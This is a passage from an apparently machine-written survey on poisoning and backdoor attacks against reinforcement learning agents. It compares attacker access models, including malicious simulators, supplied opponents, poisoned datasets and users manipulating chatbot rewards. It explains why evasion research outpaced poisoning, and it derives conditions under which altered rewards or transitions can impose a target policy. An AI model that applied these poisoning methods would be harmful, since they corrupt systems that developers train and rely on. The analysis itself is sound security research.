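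A backdoor makes an extra demand on access, because somebody has to be able to show the agent the trigger after training.

### Which attackers are plausible

Researchers who propose an attack have a reason to call the access it assumes realistic and the access assumed in earlier papers unrealistic. Their criticisms of one another are therefore more useful than their defences of their own attacks. They disagree mainly about whether it is realistic to assume that an attacker can get inside the victim's training machine.

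| Attacker | Must get into the training machine? | Power over the victim's rewards | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on the training server | Yes | Reads and changes them | At each step or after each episode |
| Malicious simulator | No | None directly | At each step |
| Supplied third-party agent | No | Only through its own moves | At each step |
| Opponent or partner in a two-agent task | No | Only through its own moves | Throughout training |
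| Contributor to a public dataset | No | Chooses those in its own records | Before training |

#### Getting into the training machine

The SleeperNets paper admits that breaking into a server looks like a strong assumption, but says such breaches are common, citing a report by the telecoms company Verizon that counted 5,175. That figure is evidence that intruders get into computer systems, but not that they tamper with reinforcement learning once inside.

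In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) object that anyone with that much access wouldn't need to poison the agent. Vyas and colleagues add that the attacker would have to get into a secure system, understand private code and write an attack that nobody notices, which they consider impractical outside academic research. Their InfrectroRL attack supports the objection because it edits a finished policy in minutes of computing time, whereas attacks during training take hours or days. An intruder might still prefer poisoning if the victim retrains often, because each new training run would replace an edited policy.

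To get access, Vyas and colleagues hide the attack in a downloaded component. They cite real incidents, including one in which attackers uploaded a malicious package that took precedence over torchtriton, a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. None of the incidents they cite was aimed at reinforcement learning. Once installed, TrojanentRL can read and change the same things as an intruder on the server, so it makes getting in easier but doesn't reduce what the attacker must control.

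#### Supplying a simulator or an opponent

An attacker can poison training without breaking into the victim's systems by distributing a malicious simulator that the victim downloads and uses to train an agent. Rathbun and colleagues note that MuJoCo and PyBullet, two widely used robotics simulators, only receive actions and return states, so the victim calculates the rewards separately. Their malicious simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent then fails to take the target action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps, which lowers the agent's genuine rewards. This attack worked at least as well as attacks that alter rewards.

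Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, by contrast, give an untrusted simulator as a practical case in which an attacker *can* tamper with rewards. Both papers can be right, because many ready-made training tasks return a reward along with each new state, while a general-purpose robotics simulator leaves the user to define the task and its reward. Assuming no access to rewards is the safer way to judge the threat, because it covers both cases.

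In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the attacker supplies a trained opponent for the victim to practise against. The opponent makes only legal moves and sees no more than an honest player would. It occasionally plays a trigger sequence and, if the victim responds with the target actions, starts to lose on purpose. This produced a working backdoor, although the success rate varied widely between games and network designs. Liu and colleagues say that developers have downloaded over 2.6 billion trained models from Hugging Face, but that figure covers models of every kind, and probably few are opponents for training other agents. They also acknowledge that the opponent has to keep track of its own reward and switch between behaviours, which slightly exceeds what a plain neural network can do. The attacker therefore has to package it with extra code, which a careful victim could inspect.

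In Mohammadi and colleagues' attack, the partner needs no trigger because the attacker aims to change the victim's whole policy. They argue that controlling a partner is more practical than altering rewards, which are often internal to the agent. But it is less reliable, since some target policies are impossible to impose through a partner. Neither attack applies to an agent that trains alone.

#### Contributing data or feedback

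The SleeperNets paper says that attacks on offline learning need weaker access, because the attacker only has to alter a fixed dataset. *Fox in the Henhouse* seems to disagree, listing BAFFLE, which hides backdoors in offline datasets, among the attacks that need to read and change the victim's training process. That description fits someone who edits a company's private data, but a contributor to a public dataset can write false records, or collect genuine ones with a badly behaved partner, as Mohammadi and colleagues suggest. Contributors control only what they submit, so someone who provides 200 of 10,000 trajectories has a budget of 2%.

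Agents that keep learning from data collected after deployment are an intermediate case. The world-model paper considers a developer who regularly updates a model with recordings from robots in use. The attacker might be an insider, or might compromise the system that logs the recordings or the service that gathers them. The attacker still needs access to some part of the data pipeline, but not to the machine that does the training.

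Ordinary users need the least access when an agent takes its rewards from their behaviour. Zhang and colleagues imagine a chatbot that tells a user "You look pretty!" and treats the reply as its reward. A user can lower that reward by pretending to be angry, without breaking into anything. The Twitter users who corrupted Tay had no special access either. People who rate language models' answers can similarly influence rewards through their ratings. But a single user affects only the rewards from their own conversations, so in a system with many users the attacker would need a large group or many fake accounts.

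## Why evasion drew more research

*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) noted that most academic work on attacks against machine learning had dealt with evasion, although people in industry worried more about model theft and poisoning. Later surveys have asked practitioners what they fear and who can access their systems, but none asked researchers how they choose their problems, so explanations for the imbalance are partly guesswork.

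Researchers have given some of the likely reasons, saying that work on reinforcement learning borrows from work on classifiers, that outsiders often can't interfere with training, and that poisoning a learner is hard to plan. Other reasons are inferred from how researchers describe their experiments and related work. Poisoning experiments may require more resources, lack a standard measure for comparison, or go by other names. A good explanation must also account for why poisoning has nearly as many attack papers as evasion but far fewer defences.

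### Methods borrowed from image classifiers

An image classifier and a game-playing policy are very similar programs. Each takes in pixels and gives a score to every option, whether the options are labels such as "cat" and "dog" or actions such as "up" and "down". To fool a classifier, an attacker calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error J. The attacker then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

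x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

To attack a policy, the attacker uses the same formula as against a classifier, treating the agent's preferred action as the correct label. Demontis and colleagues say that all existing defences for reinforcement learning also adapt techniques developed for classifiers.

Poisoning is harder to transfer because the attacker has to solve a bilevel problem, one optimisation problem nested inside another. The attacker chooses which data to alter, but can only judge the choice by working out what the victim would learn from the altered data.

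Yet researchers had also been poisoning classifiers for years. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the theory back to Kearns and Li in 1988, sixteen years before the earliest evasion papers that Demontis and colleagues cite. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) dates the bilevel formulation of poisoning to 2012. By 2022, according to *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, thousands of publications mentioned both "poisoning attack" and "supervised learning". Reinforcement learning researchers had plenty of poisoning work to draw on, and Behzadan and Munir were already poisoning game-playing agents in 2017.

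Reinforcement learning did not simply inherit the state of its defences from classifier research. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) describe poisoning defences for classifiers as well understood compared with defences against most attacks, and most evasion defences as caught in an arms race. If reinforcement learning had inherited this pattern, its defences against poisoning would be stronger than its defences against evasion.

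A better explanation is probably that evasion methods carry over from image classification to reinforcement learning more easily than poisoning methods do. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* found that the gradient method failed to poison agents that learn a policy directly, because such agents choose their actions with a lot of randomness. Poisoning defences probably have a similar problem. In a set of labelled photographs, a defender can remove pictures that don't resemble the others with the same label. But an agent that is improving keeps reaching new states, so unusual data may just be a sign of progress. Adversarial training, a defence against evasion, avoids this difficulty because it needs only a network and some altered inputs.

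### The cost of a trial

A researcher can test many evasion attacks on one trained policy, but has to train a new policy to test each poisoning attack. Suppose a study compares ten attack settings using five random seeds. For evasion, the researcher trains five policies and tries all ten settings on each. For poisoning, the researcher trains 50 policies, one for each combination of setting and seed, plus five unpoisoned policies for comparison.

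*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives running times that can be used to estimate the computing time required. Pretraining one model for Miniworld, a simulated 3D environment, took about 13.1 hours on a data-centre GPU. The table uses that figure for every training run. The last two rows add three defences, each of which needs its own set of policies because it changes how the agent learns.

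| Study with five seeds and ten attack settings | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, no defence | 5 | 50 |
| GPU-hours, no defence | 65.5 | 655 |
| Training runs, three defences | 15 | 150 |
| GPU-hours, three defences | 196.5 | 1,965 |

Chance differences between training runs further increase the computation that poisoning experiments need. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, and an attack lowers the average score by 15. An evasion researcher can compare each policy's scores before and during the attack. If the drop varies between policies with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the average drop across five policies has a standard error of 5/√5, or about 2.2 points, so a drop of 15 is easy to distinguish from chance.

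The poisoning researcher has to compare five poisoned policies with five different clean ones. The standard error of that difference is √(20²/5 + 20²/5), or 12.6 points, which is almost as large as the effect. Using the same seeds for both groups may not help much, because one altered reward can change the agent's next action and everything that follows. Reducing the standard error to 5 points requires 32 runs in each group. With ten attack settings and one clean group, that makes 352 training runs.

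The attacker may also need computing power. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that some earlier attacks needed at least as much computing as the victim's own training, and calls this impractical for deep reinforcement learning. If an attack needed the same amount of computing as the training, the 50 runs in the example would use as much as 100 training runs without an attack.

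However, some evasion attacks take a lot of computation, and some poisoning attacks take little. Demontis and colleagues describe an evasion attack by Russo and colleagues in which the attacker is a reinforcement learning agent, rewarded when the victim does badly. Training a new attacker for each combination of the ten settings and five policies would take 50 training runs, as many as the poisoning study. By contrast, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) found that observations from as few as 1,000 steps could be enough to prepare an effective evasion attack, in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

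Poisoning researchers can use less compute by sharing early training across runs. In the Miniworld example, the stage in which the model adapts to poisoned rewards took 2.7 hours. Pretraining five models and running that stage ten times from each would take about 200 GPU-hours (5 × 13.1 + 50 × 2.7) instead of 655. Researchers can also choose small tasks, and seem to have done so, since poisoning studies use Atari games less often than evasion studies do.

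The difference in compute also doesn't match the pattern of research. In the table, poisoning takes ten times as many training runs as evasion, with or without defences. If compute were the main reason poisoning is less studied, poisoning research should be about as far behind on attacks as on defences, but the two gaps differ. Compute has probably had more effect on which tasks poisoning researchers use than on whether they study poisoning at all.

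### Who can reach the training process

Andam and colleagues argue for studying attacks on finished policies because attackers cannot always get the access needed to interfere with training, and because teams of cooperating agents are "arguably more vulnerable when deployed". Researchers who train agents in simulators on their own computers may well not think of training as something outsiders can attack. Still, four of the eight earlier attacks Andam and colleagues compare with their own take place during training.

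Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues tested the assumption about access in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what third parties could access in their systems.

| Attack | What outsiders must be able to reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion without knowledge of the model (black-box) | Inputs to the finished model | 34.6% |
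| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs to the finished model | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model (white-box) | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |

Black-box evasion was possible about five times as often as direct poisoning, which supports the argument about access. But white-box evasion was possible less often than poisoning, and according to Andam and colleagues, researchers have mostly studied test-time attacks on cooperating agents under white-box assumptions. Andam and colleagues also assume that their attacker can alter what the agents perceive, and say their study does not cover how the attacker gets this ability.

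*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, who looked for real attackers using gradients and found none. The popularity of gradient-based evasion as a research topic is therefore not explained by how easily a real attacker could carry it out.

Training data is also less private than it seems. In the 2023 survey, 71.6% of participants said that third parties had no access to their training data, but at least 42% of that group took some of it from public sources, where an outsider could already have altered it. Of all participants, 48.1% started from someone else's model and trained it further. The survey covers AI in general, and reinforcement learning is also vulnerable through third-party simulators and human feedback. It was more reasonable to assume that training was private in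 2017, when researchers usually attacked game-playing agents in a laboratory, than it is now.

### What practitioners fear

Researchers would probably have favoured poisoning if they had followed industry's concerns. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten answers named poisoning, four named backdoors, and two named adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, which Kumar and colleagues suggest may be because none of the organisations had physical products such as cars or drones. They also suggest that the fame of the chatbot Tay may explain the concern about poisoning.

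*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* overstates this result by citing it as showing that poisoning is industry's most critical security concern when it uses learned models. Ten of the 28 organisations chose poisoning, more than chose any other attack but not a majority. The published answers also add up to 29, even though each organisation could choose only one attack. The sample had no startups, most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe, and 22 of the 28 worked in fields where security is especially important.

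A 2022 survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues points the same way, though less strongly. Grosse and colleagues asked participants about their most pressing security challenges before mentioning any particular attack. Seven answers named poisoning and three named evasion, but ordinary security problems such as access control came up 35 times. When participants later explained why a given attack did or didn't matter to them, the most common reason for dismissing either attack was that outsiders could not reach the data. This reason came up 14 times for poisoning and 11 times for evasion, a difference too small to explain much.

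The answers also suggest that some people don't think of evasion as an attack. Six participants said it mattered but was not a security problem, and one of them suggested that it might be overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to cope with new inputs. Five others dismissed evasion for reasons related to training data, so they had confused it with poisoning. When Grosse and colleagues asked about real incidents, participants described three cases of evasion and two of poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants doubted that these were deliberate. In one of the poisoning cases, people hired to label data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

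More recent studies are smaller. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people, one of whom mentioned data poisoning and another interference with development pipelines. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals and found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security, but not with a background in machine learning alone. If that holds more widely, researchers trained in machine learning may be slow to take up the concerns of security staff. The sample is very small, however, and only one of the 12 had worked with reinforcement learning, compared with 6.5% of respondents in the 2022 survey.

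The earliest of these surveys came out three years after the first evasion attacks on policies, so the surveys can't explain why evasion research got ahead. They do show that industry's fears were not the reason. Since 2020, poisoning researchers have been able to cite those fears to justify their work.

### Planning against a learner

*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* gives three reasons why an online agent is harder to poison than a classifier:

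- **Future data doesn't exist yet.** Someone poisoning a classifier can read the whole dataset before deciding what to alter, but an online agent produces its data as it learns.
- **Actions have delayed effects.** Immediate rewards are therefore a poor guide for the attacker.
- **The environment may be unknown.** The attacker may not be able to predict where an action leads, and experimenting can cost too much, for instance in financial market making.

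Earlier attacks each avoided at least one of these problems. According to the paper, Behzadan and Munir ignored delayed effects, Ma and colleagues worked with a fixed dataset, and Rakhsha and colleagues gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the environment. In the paper's own attack, the attacker has to guess which training updates are most vulnerable, and then how best to use limited power on them. The paper appeared in 2020, and its attack was, as far as its authors knew, the first practical way to poison deep reinforcement learning agents that learn a policy directly. Huang and colleagues had attacked trained policies of that kind three years earlier.

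These problems are serious for an attacker who wants the best possible attack, but an effective one can be much simpler. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker makes up a false reward rule before training and applies it throughout. To the agent, this looks like an ordinary environment with fixed rules. Any algorithm good enough to learn the real task will also learn the false one, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the agent's path. The attack lowered the performance of several standard algorithms in most of the tests.

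Evasion has planning problems too. According to Demontis and colleagues, Tekgul and colleagues argue that a practical attacker can't calculate a new perturbation for every state, because the state changes before the calculation finishes. Tekgul's group instead prepares perturbations in advance that work in many different states.

The feedback between agent and data may be a bigger obstacle for defenders. To detect evasion, a developer can compare the agent's current behaviour with a model from before the attack. Lin and colleagues' detector does this by predicting the next video frame. A developer whose agent is under attack from the first day of training has no earlier model to trust, and the only reward ever recorded for an action may be the false one. Everitt and colleagues' "decoupled" reinforcement learning addresses this by using trustworthy information from outside, but someone has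 to supply that information and protect it from the attacker.

### No common yardstick

Poisoning studies set limits on the attacker in different units, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* had to adapt its attack to the setting of the earlier *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* to compare the two attacks.

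Defences suffer more from this than attacks do. A researcher can show that an attack works with one victim that learns the wrong thing, but showing that a defence works requires arguing that no attack within some limit would succeed, and that argument means little if other researchers use a different limit. The result also depends on which attack is used to test the defence. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* discusses a robust learning algorithm whose developers had tested it on deep reinforcement learning with an attack called reward flipping. The paper found this attack rather inefficient and warns that weak tests can give "a false sense of security".

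But the lack of a standard measure could be a result of neglect as much as a cause. Shared benchmarks usually appear once many people work on a problem and want to compare results. Evasion researchers took their limit on pixel changes from earlier work on classifiers, but they also lack a unified way to evaluate security. Demontis and colleagues call for a consistent framework for evaluating poisoning and evasion attacks, and the defences against them, at least in driving.

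### Work under other names

Some poisoning research is easy to miss because it belongs to other subjects. Much of it concerns bandits, problems like the two-action example, where no choice affects later ones. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites eight poisoning attacks on bandits and small decision problems, but only one earlier attack on the rewards of a deep reinforcement learning agent.

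Research on defences is even more scattered. The same paper lists six studies under "robust learning algorithms": two on bandits, three on small decision problems and one on a simplified form of deep reinforcement learning. None appears in Demontis and colleagues' table of defences. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cite a paper on "misinformation attacks" on Markov games, which are decision problems with several players, and another on "saving" bandits through limited data verification. Everitt and colleagues write about corrupted rewards. A search for "poisoning" and "deep reinforcement learning" could miss all of these.

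Inconsistent naming makes the gap look larger than it is, but it can't explain all of it, because poisoning defences are still a minority after adding the papers missing from the two surveys. Some evasion-related work also appears under other names, such as robust control or adversarial policies.

### Why the gap is wider for defences

Reinforcement learning appears to have fewer poisoning defences relative to attacks than other areas of machine learning. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed more than 80 papers on poisoning outside reinforcement learning. About 65% covered attacks and 46% covered defences, including 11% that covered both, or roughly seven defence papers for every ten on attacks. For reinforcement learning, the tables of Demontis and colleagues list five poisoning defences and 16 poisoning attacks, or about three defences for every ten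 attacks. Reviewers choose what to include, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the difference is large.

Reinforcement learning has fewer poisoning defences than classification, and problems specific to reinforcement learning explain this better than limited access to training data or the need to retrain. The agent's data changes as it learns, so filters that work on a fixed dataset may not transfer, and a developer may have no clean record for comparison. Without an agreed attack budget, it is also hard to show that a defence works. Access and retraining can't fully explain the gap because poisoning a classifier also requires access to its training data and testing a defence for one also requires retraining, although training an agent often takes more compute.

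The gap between evasion and poisoning is much smaller for attacks than for defences. Evasion researchers started quickly on deep neural networks because they could borrow methods and run experiments easily, while many poisoning researchers worked on bandits and other small problems. By 2022, poisoning researchers had attacks on deep reinforcement learning that required no knowledge of the algorithm or the environment. Anyone developing a defence could test it against these attacks. Of the ten defence papers missing from the two surveys, at least six date from 2022 or later, so part of the gap in defences may be a delay.

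## When altered rewards or dynamics can impose a policy

An attacker with a target policy looks for the smallest change to training that makes this policy look better to the agent than every alternative. The attacker also sets a margin by which it must be better, because the agent could choose another policy if the two were tied.

In the two-action example, with the light off, action A gives 1.0 and action B gives 0.6, and the attacker wants the agent to take B. The attacker can lower A's reward by more than 0.4, or lower A's reward and raise B's by more than 0.2 each, which halves the largest change to either reward. Once the agent has switched to B, an attacker who lowers only A's reward has to alter almost nothing, because the agent rarely takes A. An attacker who also raises B's reward has to keep doing so on every step, or the agent will learn that B gives only 0.6 and go back to A.

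### Altering a stored dataset

An attacker who poisons a stored dataset pays only once, so there is no reason to leave B's rewards alone. Ma and colleagues study an offline agent that averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates from the records where each action leads, and computes the best policy from these estimates. The attacker replaces the recorded rewards r⁰ with false rewards r by solving this problem:

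minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

Here π† is the target policy, ε is the margin, and Q is the table of Q-values the agent computes from the false rewards. The problem is convex, so standard software can find a globally optimal attack.

The smallest attack depends on how the attacker measures the change, ‖r − r⁰‖. Suppose the dataset has 100 records of each action and the attacker wants B to win by 0.1. Lowering A's rewards by 0.5 gives a total change of 50, and so does lowering A's rewards by 0.25 and raising B's by 0.25. If the attacker takes the square root of the summed squares, which penalises large changes more, the change is 5 for the attack on A alone and about 3.5 for the attack on both. Minimising the total change tends to produce attacks that alter only a few records, which Ma and colleagues say may be easier to carry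 out and harder to detect.

This attack can impose any target policy on an agent that keeps a table of Q-values. Each table corresponds to exactly one set of rewards, so the attacker can choose a table and calculate the rewards that produce it. For example, the target action could have a Q-value of ε in every state, and every other action a Q-value of 0. The target action must then give a reward of (1 − γ)ε, and every other action −γε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, these rewards are 0.1 and −0.9. The argument requires negative rewards, which some environments don't allow.

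The further the target policy's Q-values initially fall short, the more the attacker has to change the rewards. In Ma and colleagues' two-state example, staying has a Q-value of 10 and moving has 9, so making moving's Q-value higher by 1 means shifting the difference between them by 2. The theory bounds the size of the smallest sufficient change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards, between 0.1 and 3.8. Its actual size is 2.

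In a grid-world test with one goal nearby and a more valuable one further away, the attacker sent the agent to the distant goal by changing the recorded rewards by 0.38, on a measure that puts the size of all the recorded rewards at 11.09. In a simulated vehicle with 400 recorded steps, a change of 0.73, against 112.94, moved the vehicle's stopping point, though only by one unit. The attacker could impose any policy in the grid world but had less choice with the vehicle, because its controller can learn only certain simple rules.

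### How large each change must be

An attacker who poisons an online agent may be able to change each reward by at most Δ. Zhang and colleagues calculate one value of Δ below which no attack can impose the target policy, and a higher value above which some attack always can.

The lower threshold follows from the limit on how far an attacker can shift a Q-value. Adding Δ to every reward raises each Q-value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ). Zhang and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the agent's learning, no attack can keep a Q-value further than this from its true value. At best, the attacker lowers the preferred action's Q-value by Δ/(1 − γ) and raises the target action's by the same amount. If their true Q-values differ by g, the attack must fail when Δ is below (1 − γ)g/2. When the attacker wants to change the agent's choice in several states, g is the largest gap among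 those states. If Δ is too small to close even the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state, the agent eventually learns the correct policy everywhere.

The upper threshold follows from working backwards from the Q-values the attacker wants to the rewards that produce them, as in Ma and colleagues' argument. To close a gap g, the attacker can move each Q-value by slightly more than g/2. An action's reward equals its Q-value minus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, so moving every Q-value by g/2 changes each reward by at most g/2 + γg/2. Any Δ above (1 + γ)g/2 is therefore enough.

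In the two-action example, g is 0.4. If the agent cares only about the next reward (γ = 0), both thresholds are 0.2, which matches the attack that moves both rewards by slightly more than 0.2. With γ = 0.9, the thresholds are 0.02 and 0.38. The same attack still works, but its size is now between the thresholds, where the formulas don't determine whether an attack can succeed. The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one at γ = 0.9 and 199 times at γ = 0.99, so the thresholds are little help in judging attacks on agents that plan far ahead.

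Zhang and colleagues tested their thresholds on the five-state corridor, where each move carries a penalty of 0.1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks with a limit of 0.1 succeeded, so the upper threshold is higher than it needs to be.

#### Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

Even when an attack is possible, it may be slow. A non-adaptive attacker fixes a false reward for each action in each state and waits for the agent to learn. If the agent has two actions and explores with ε = 0.1, it makes a non-preferred move with probability 0.05. If it must make four such moves in a row to reach the state the attacker cares about, the chance is 1 in 160,000. The waiting time grows exponentially with the number of such moves required.

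Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker avoids this wait by leading the agent to each target state in turn. It teaches the target states furthest from the start first, and chooses routes that don't undo what the agent has already learned. The guarantee on the attack's speed weakens with each extra target state. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it weakens by a factor of 20 each time, which comes to 8,000 for three target states and 3.2 million for five. The guarantee is therefore polynomial only when there are few target states.

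In the corridor, the agent's Q-table did not match the target policy for about 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps under a non-adaptive attack, and for about 30 under the adaptive one. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, which could change each reward by up to 1, while the non-adaptive attack could change it by only 0.2. When both had a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better. But with a larger limit of 2, as the corridor grew from three to twelve states, the time the non-adaptive attack needed grew roughly exponentially, while the time the adaptive attack needed grew linearly.

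The agent in these tests was also unusually easy to manipulate. Its learning rate was 0.9, so each update gave the old estimate only a tenth of the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, an attacker would have to change the reward by nine times as much to have the same effect on an estimate in a single step.

### Why the total cost can grow slowly

The total amount by which the attacker changes rewards depends on how often the agent makes the choices that the attacker has to poison. If the attacker lowers only A's reward, by 0.5, then A appears to give 0.5 and B gives 0.6. Each time the agent takes A, it appears to lose 0.1. If these apparent losses add up to R over training, the agent has taken A at most R/0.1 = 10R times. The attacker lowers the reward by 0.5 each time, so the total change is at most 5R.

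A no-regret learner's average loss against the best policy shrinks to zero, so R grows more slowly than the number of steps. Under this attack, the better the agent is at finding the best policy for the rewards it sees, the sooner it settles on the target policy and the less the attacker has to alter.

Suppose a learner takes A about √T times in T steps. The table compares two attacks that both make B appear better by 0.1.

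| | Lower A by 0.5 | Lower A by 0.25 and raise B by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per step | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total change over 10,000 steps | 50 | 2,500 |
| Total change over 1,000,000 steps | 500 | 250,000 |

When the attacker lowers only A's reward, the total change to the rewards grows faster for some agents. An agent that always explores with ε = 0.1 takes A on 5% of steps throughout training, so the attacker changes the reward by an average of 0.025 per step, or 25,000 over a million steps. This total grows in proportion to training time, though it is still only a tenth of the change needed when altering both rewards.

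Rakhsha and colleagues prove a general version for environments with many states. Their attacker leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged and lowers the reward for every other action just enough to impose the target policy. They show that it is enough to compare the target policy with its "neighbours", which differ from it in only one state. An environment with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, but the target policy has only 100 neighbours. If a neighbour rarely visits the state where it differs, the attacker has to cut the reward there by more to have the same effect on the average reward.

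They tested the attack on a four-state environment with UCRL, a standard no-regret algorithm. The average cost per step fell towards zero when the attacker left the target actions alone, but the total cost kept growing in proportion to time when the attacker used the changes that minimized the cost for an offline agent, which included changes to the target actions.

### A test for linear problems

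So far, the attacker could change the reward for one action without affecting the agent's estimate for another, because the agent kept its estimates in a table. Agents in large environments have to generalise. In a linear Markov decision process, each action in each state has a list of d numbers called features, φ(s, a). The reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the agent has to learn the weights θ. The probabilities of moving to each next state are also linear in the features.

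Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether an attacker can impose a target policy in such an environment at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. The test looks for false weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value must exceed every other action's by at least ε.
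- In those states, the false weights must give the target action its true reward, φ(s, π†(s))·θ† = φ(s, π†(s))·θ, so that the attacker pays nothing when the agent obeys.
- The false weights must not be too large: ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d, the same limit that applies to the true weights.

This is a convex quadratic program, so a computer can reliably find the largest margin, ε*. The environment is attackable if and only if ε* is positive.

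If ε* is positive, the attacker can use the false weights to calculate rewards whenever the agent departs from the target policy, and leave all other rewards unchanged. The target policy then looks best to the agent by a clear margin, so a no-regret learner departs from it less and less often.

When ε* is zero or negative, the proof works by contradiction, using a standard algorithm called LSVI-UCB. If an attacker could make this algorithm follow the target policy almost all the time with little tampering, the algorithm's estimates would supply false weights that satisfied every constraint by a positive margin, which is impossible when ε* is zero or negative. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such an environment intrinsically robust. The name slightly overstates the result, because the proof needs only one ordinary learner that resists limited tampering, and others might not. An attacker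 willing to tamper at every step may also succeed.

#### How honest rewards can protect the agent

A one-step problem shows how an environment can be robust. Suppose an agent recommends articles, each described by two features whose true weights are 1 and 0. The attacker wants it to recommend article B, which has features (0.4, 0) and gives a reward of 0.4. Article C has features (0.8, 0), twice B's, and gives a reward of 0.8.

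If the attacker reports a reward of 0.3 whenever the agent recommends C, the agent may switch to B for a while. But each true reward of 0.4 from B is evidence that the first weight is 1, which raises the agent's estimate of C's reward towards 0.8. Any false weights that give B its true reward of 0.4 must give C a reward of 0.8, so ε* is −0.4. The attacker could instead make B's reward negative, since C would then look twice as bad, but it would have to alter the reward every time the agent recommended B.

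The result can change if C has a feature that B lacks. If C's features are (0.6, 0.6), its true reward is 0.6. The attacker can set the second weight to −1, which reduces C's apparent reward to 0 without affecting B. B then looks better by 0.4, and the attack takes little effort. If C's features are (0.8, 0.2), the attacker would need a second weight below −2 to make C look worse than B. The weights can't go below −1, so the agent is safe again.

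In problems with several steps, one action's features can't be twice another's, because the features also determine probabilities, which must add up to 1. Such problems can still be robust in less obvious ways.

#### Testing the prediction on deep reinforcement learning

Few real tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural-network method called CTRL to learn features that make a task approximately linear. They tried four standard tasks, with target policies such as running backwards for Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot. For each task, they collected 100 sets of learned features that the test labelled attackable and 100 that it labelled robust. They then used each set to attack an agent for up to 20,000 episodes.

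| Task | Labelled attackable: agent learned the target behaviour | Labelled robust: agent did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The growth of the attacker's total cost also slowed in every case labelled attackable, and did not slow in 92% to 100% of cases labelled robust.

These figures support the test, but they don't show which tasks are safe. CTRL's training is partly random, so the same task was attackable in some runs and robust in others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues stopped training early and adjusted CTRL's settings by hand until they had enough attackable and robust cases. Some of the robust cases may therefore be due more to half-trained features than to the task. The experiment also used the attack built from the quadratic program, so it is not surprising that the attack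 failed when the program found no positive margin. A different attack might have worked.

The label is least reliable where it depends on the features. In a separate experiment on artificial problems, adding noise to the reward weights rarely changed the label when the margin was clearly positive or negative. When the margin was between −0.1 and 0.1, the highest noise level cut the test's accuracy from 98% to 60%. Even low levels of noise in the features often reversed the label, and in a deep reinforcement learning task the features have to be estimated. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues conclude that the test predicts attacks on the original environments, but their experiments better support the warning, made elsewhere in the paper, that the test may offer no guarantee there.

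### Changing where actions lead

An attacker who can't change the rewards may be able to change the transitions. Rakhsha and colleagues' attack finds the state from which the target policy does worst and makes unwanted actions lead there more often, so those actions have worse consequences even though the rewards are unchanged.

Changing the transitions works only if the attacker can send the agent to a state with a low enough reward. Suppose the attacker can make action A sometimes lead to a low-reward state for one step before the agent returns to the choice between A and B. If that state gives a reward of 0 and A leads there with probability p, an agent that always takes A earns an average of 1/(1 + p) per step, which is below B's 0.6 if p is more than two-thirds. But if the state gives 0.5, the agent averages 0.75 even when A leads there every time, so the attack can't succeed. If every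 state and action gave the same reward, no change to the transitions could make one policy better than another.

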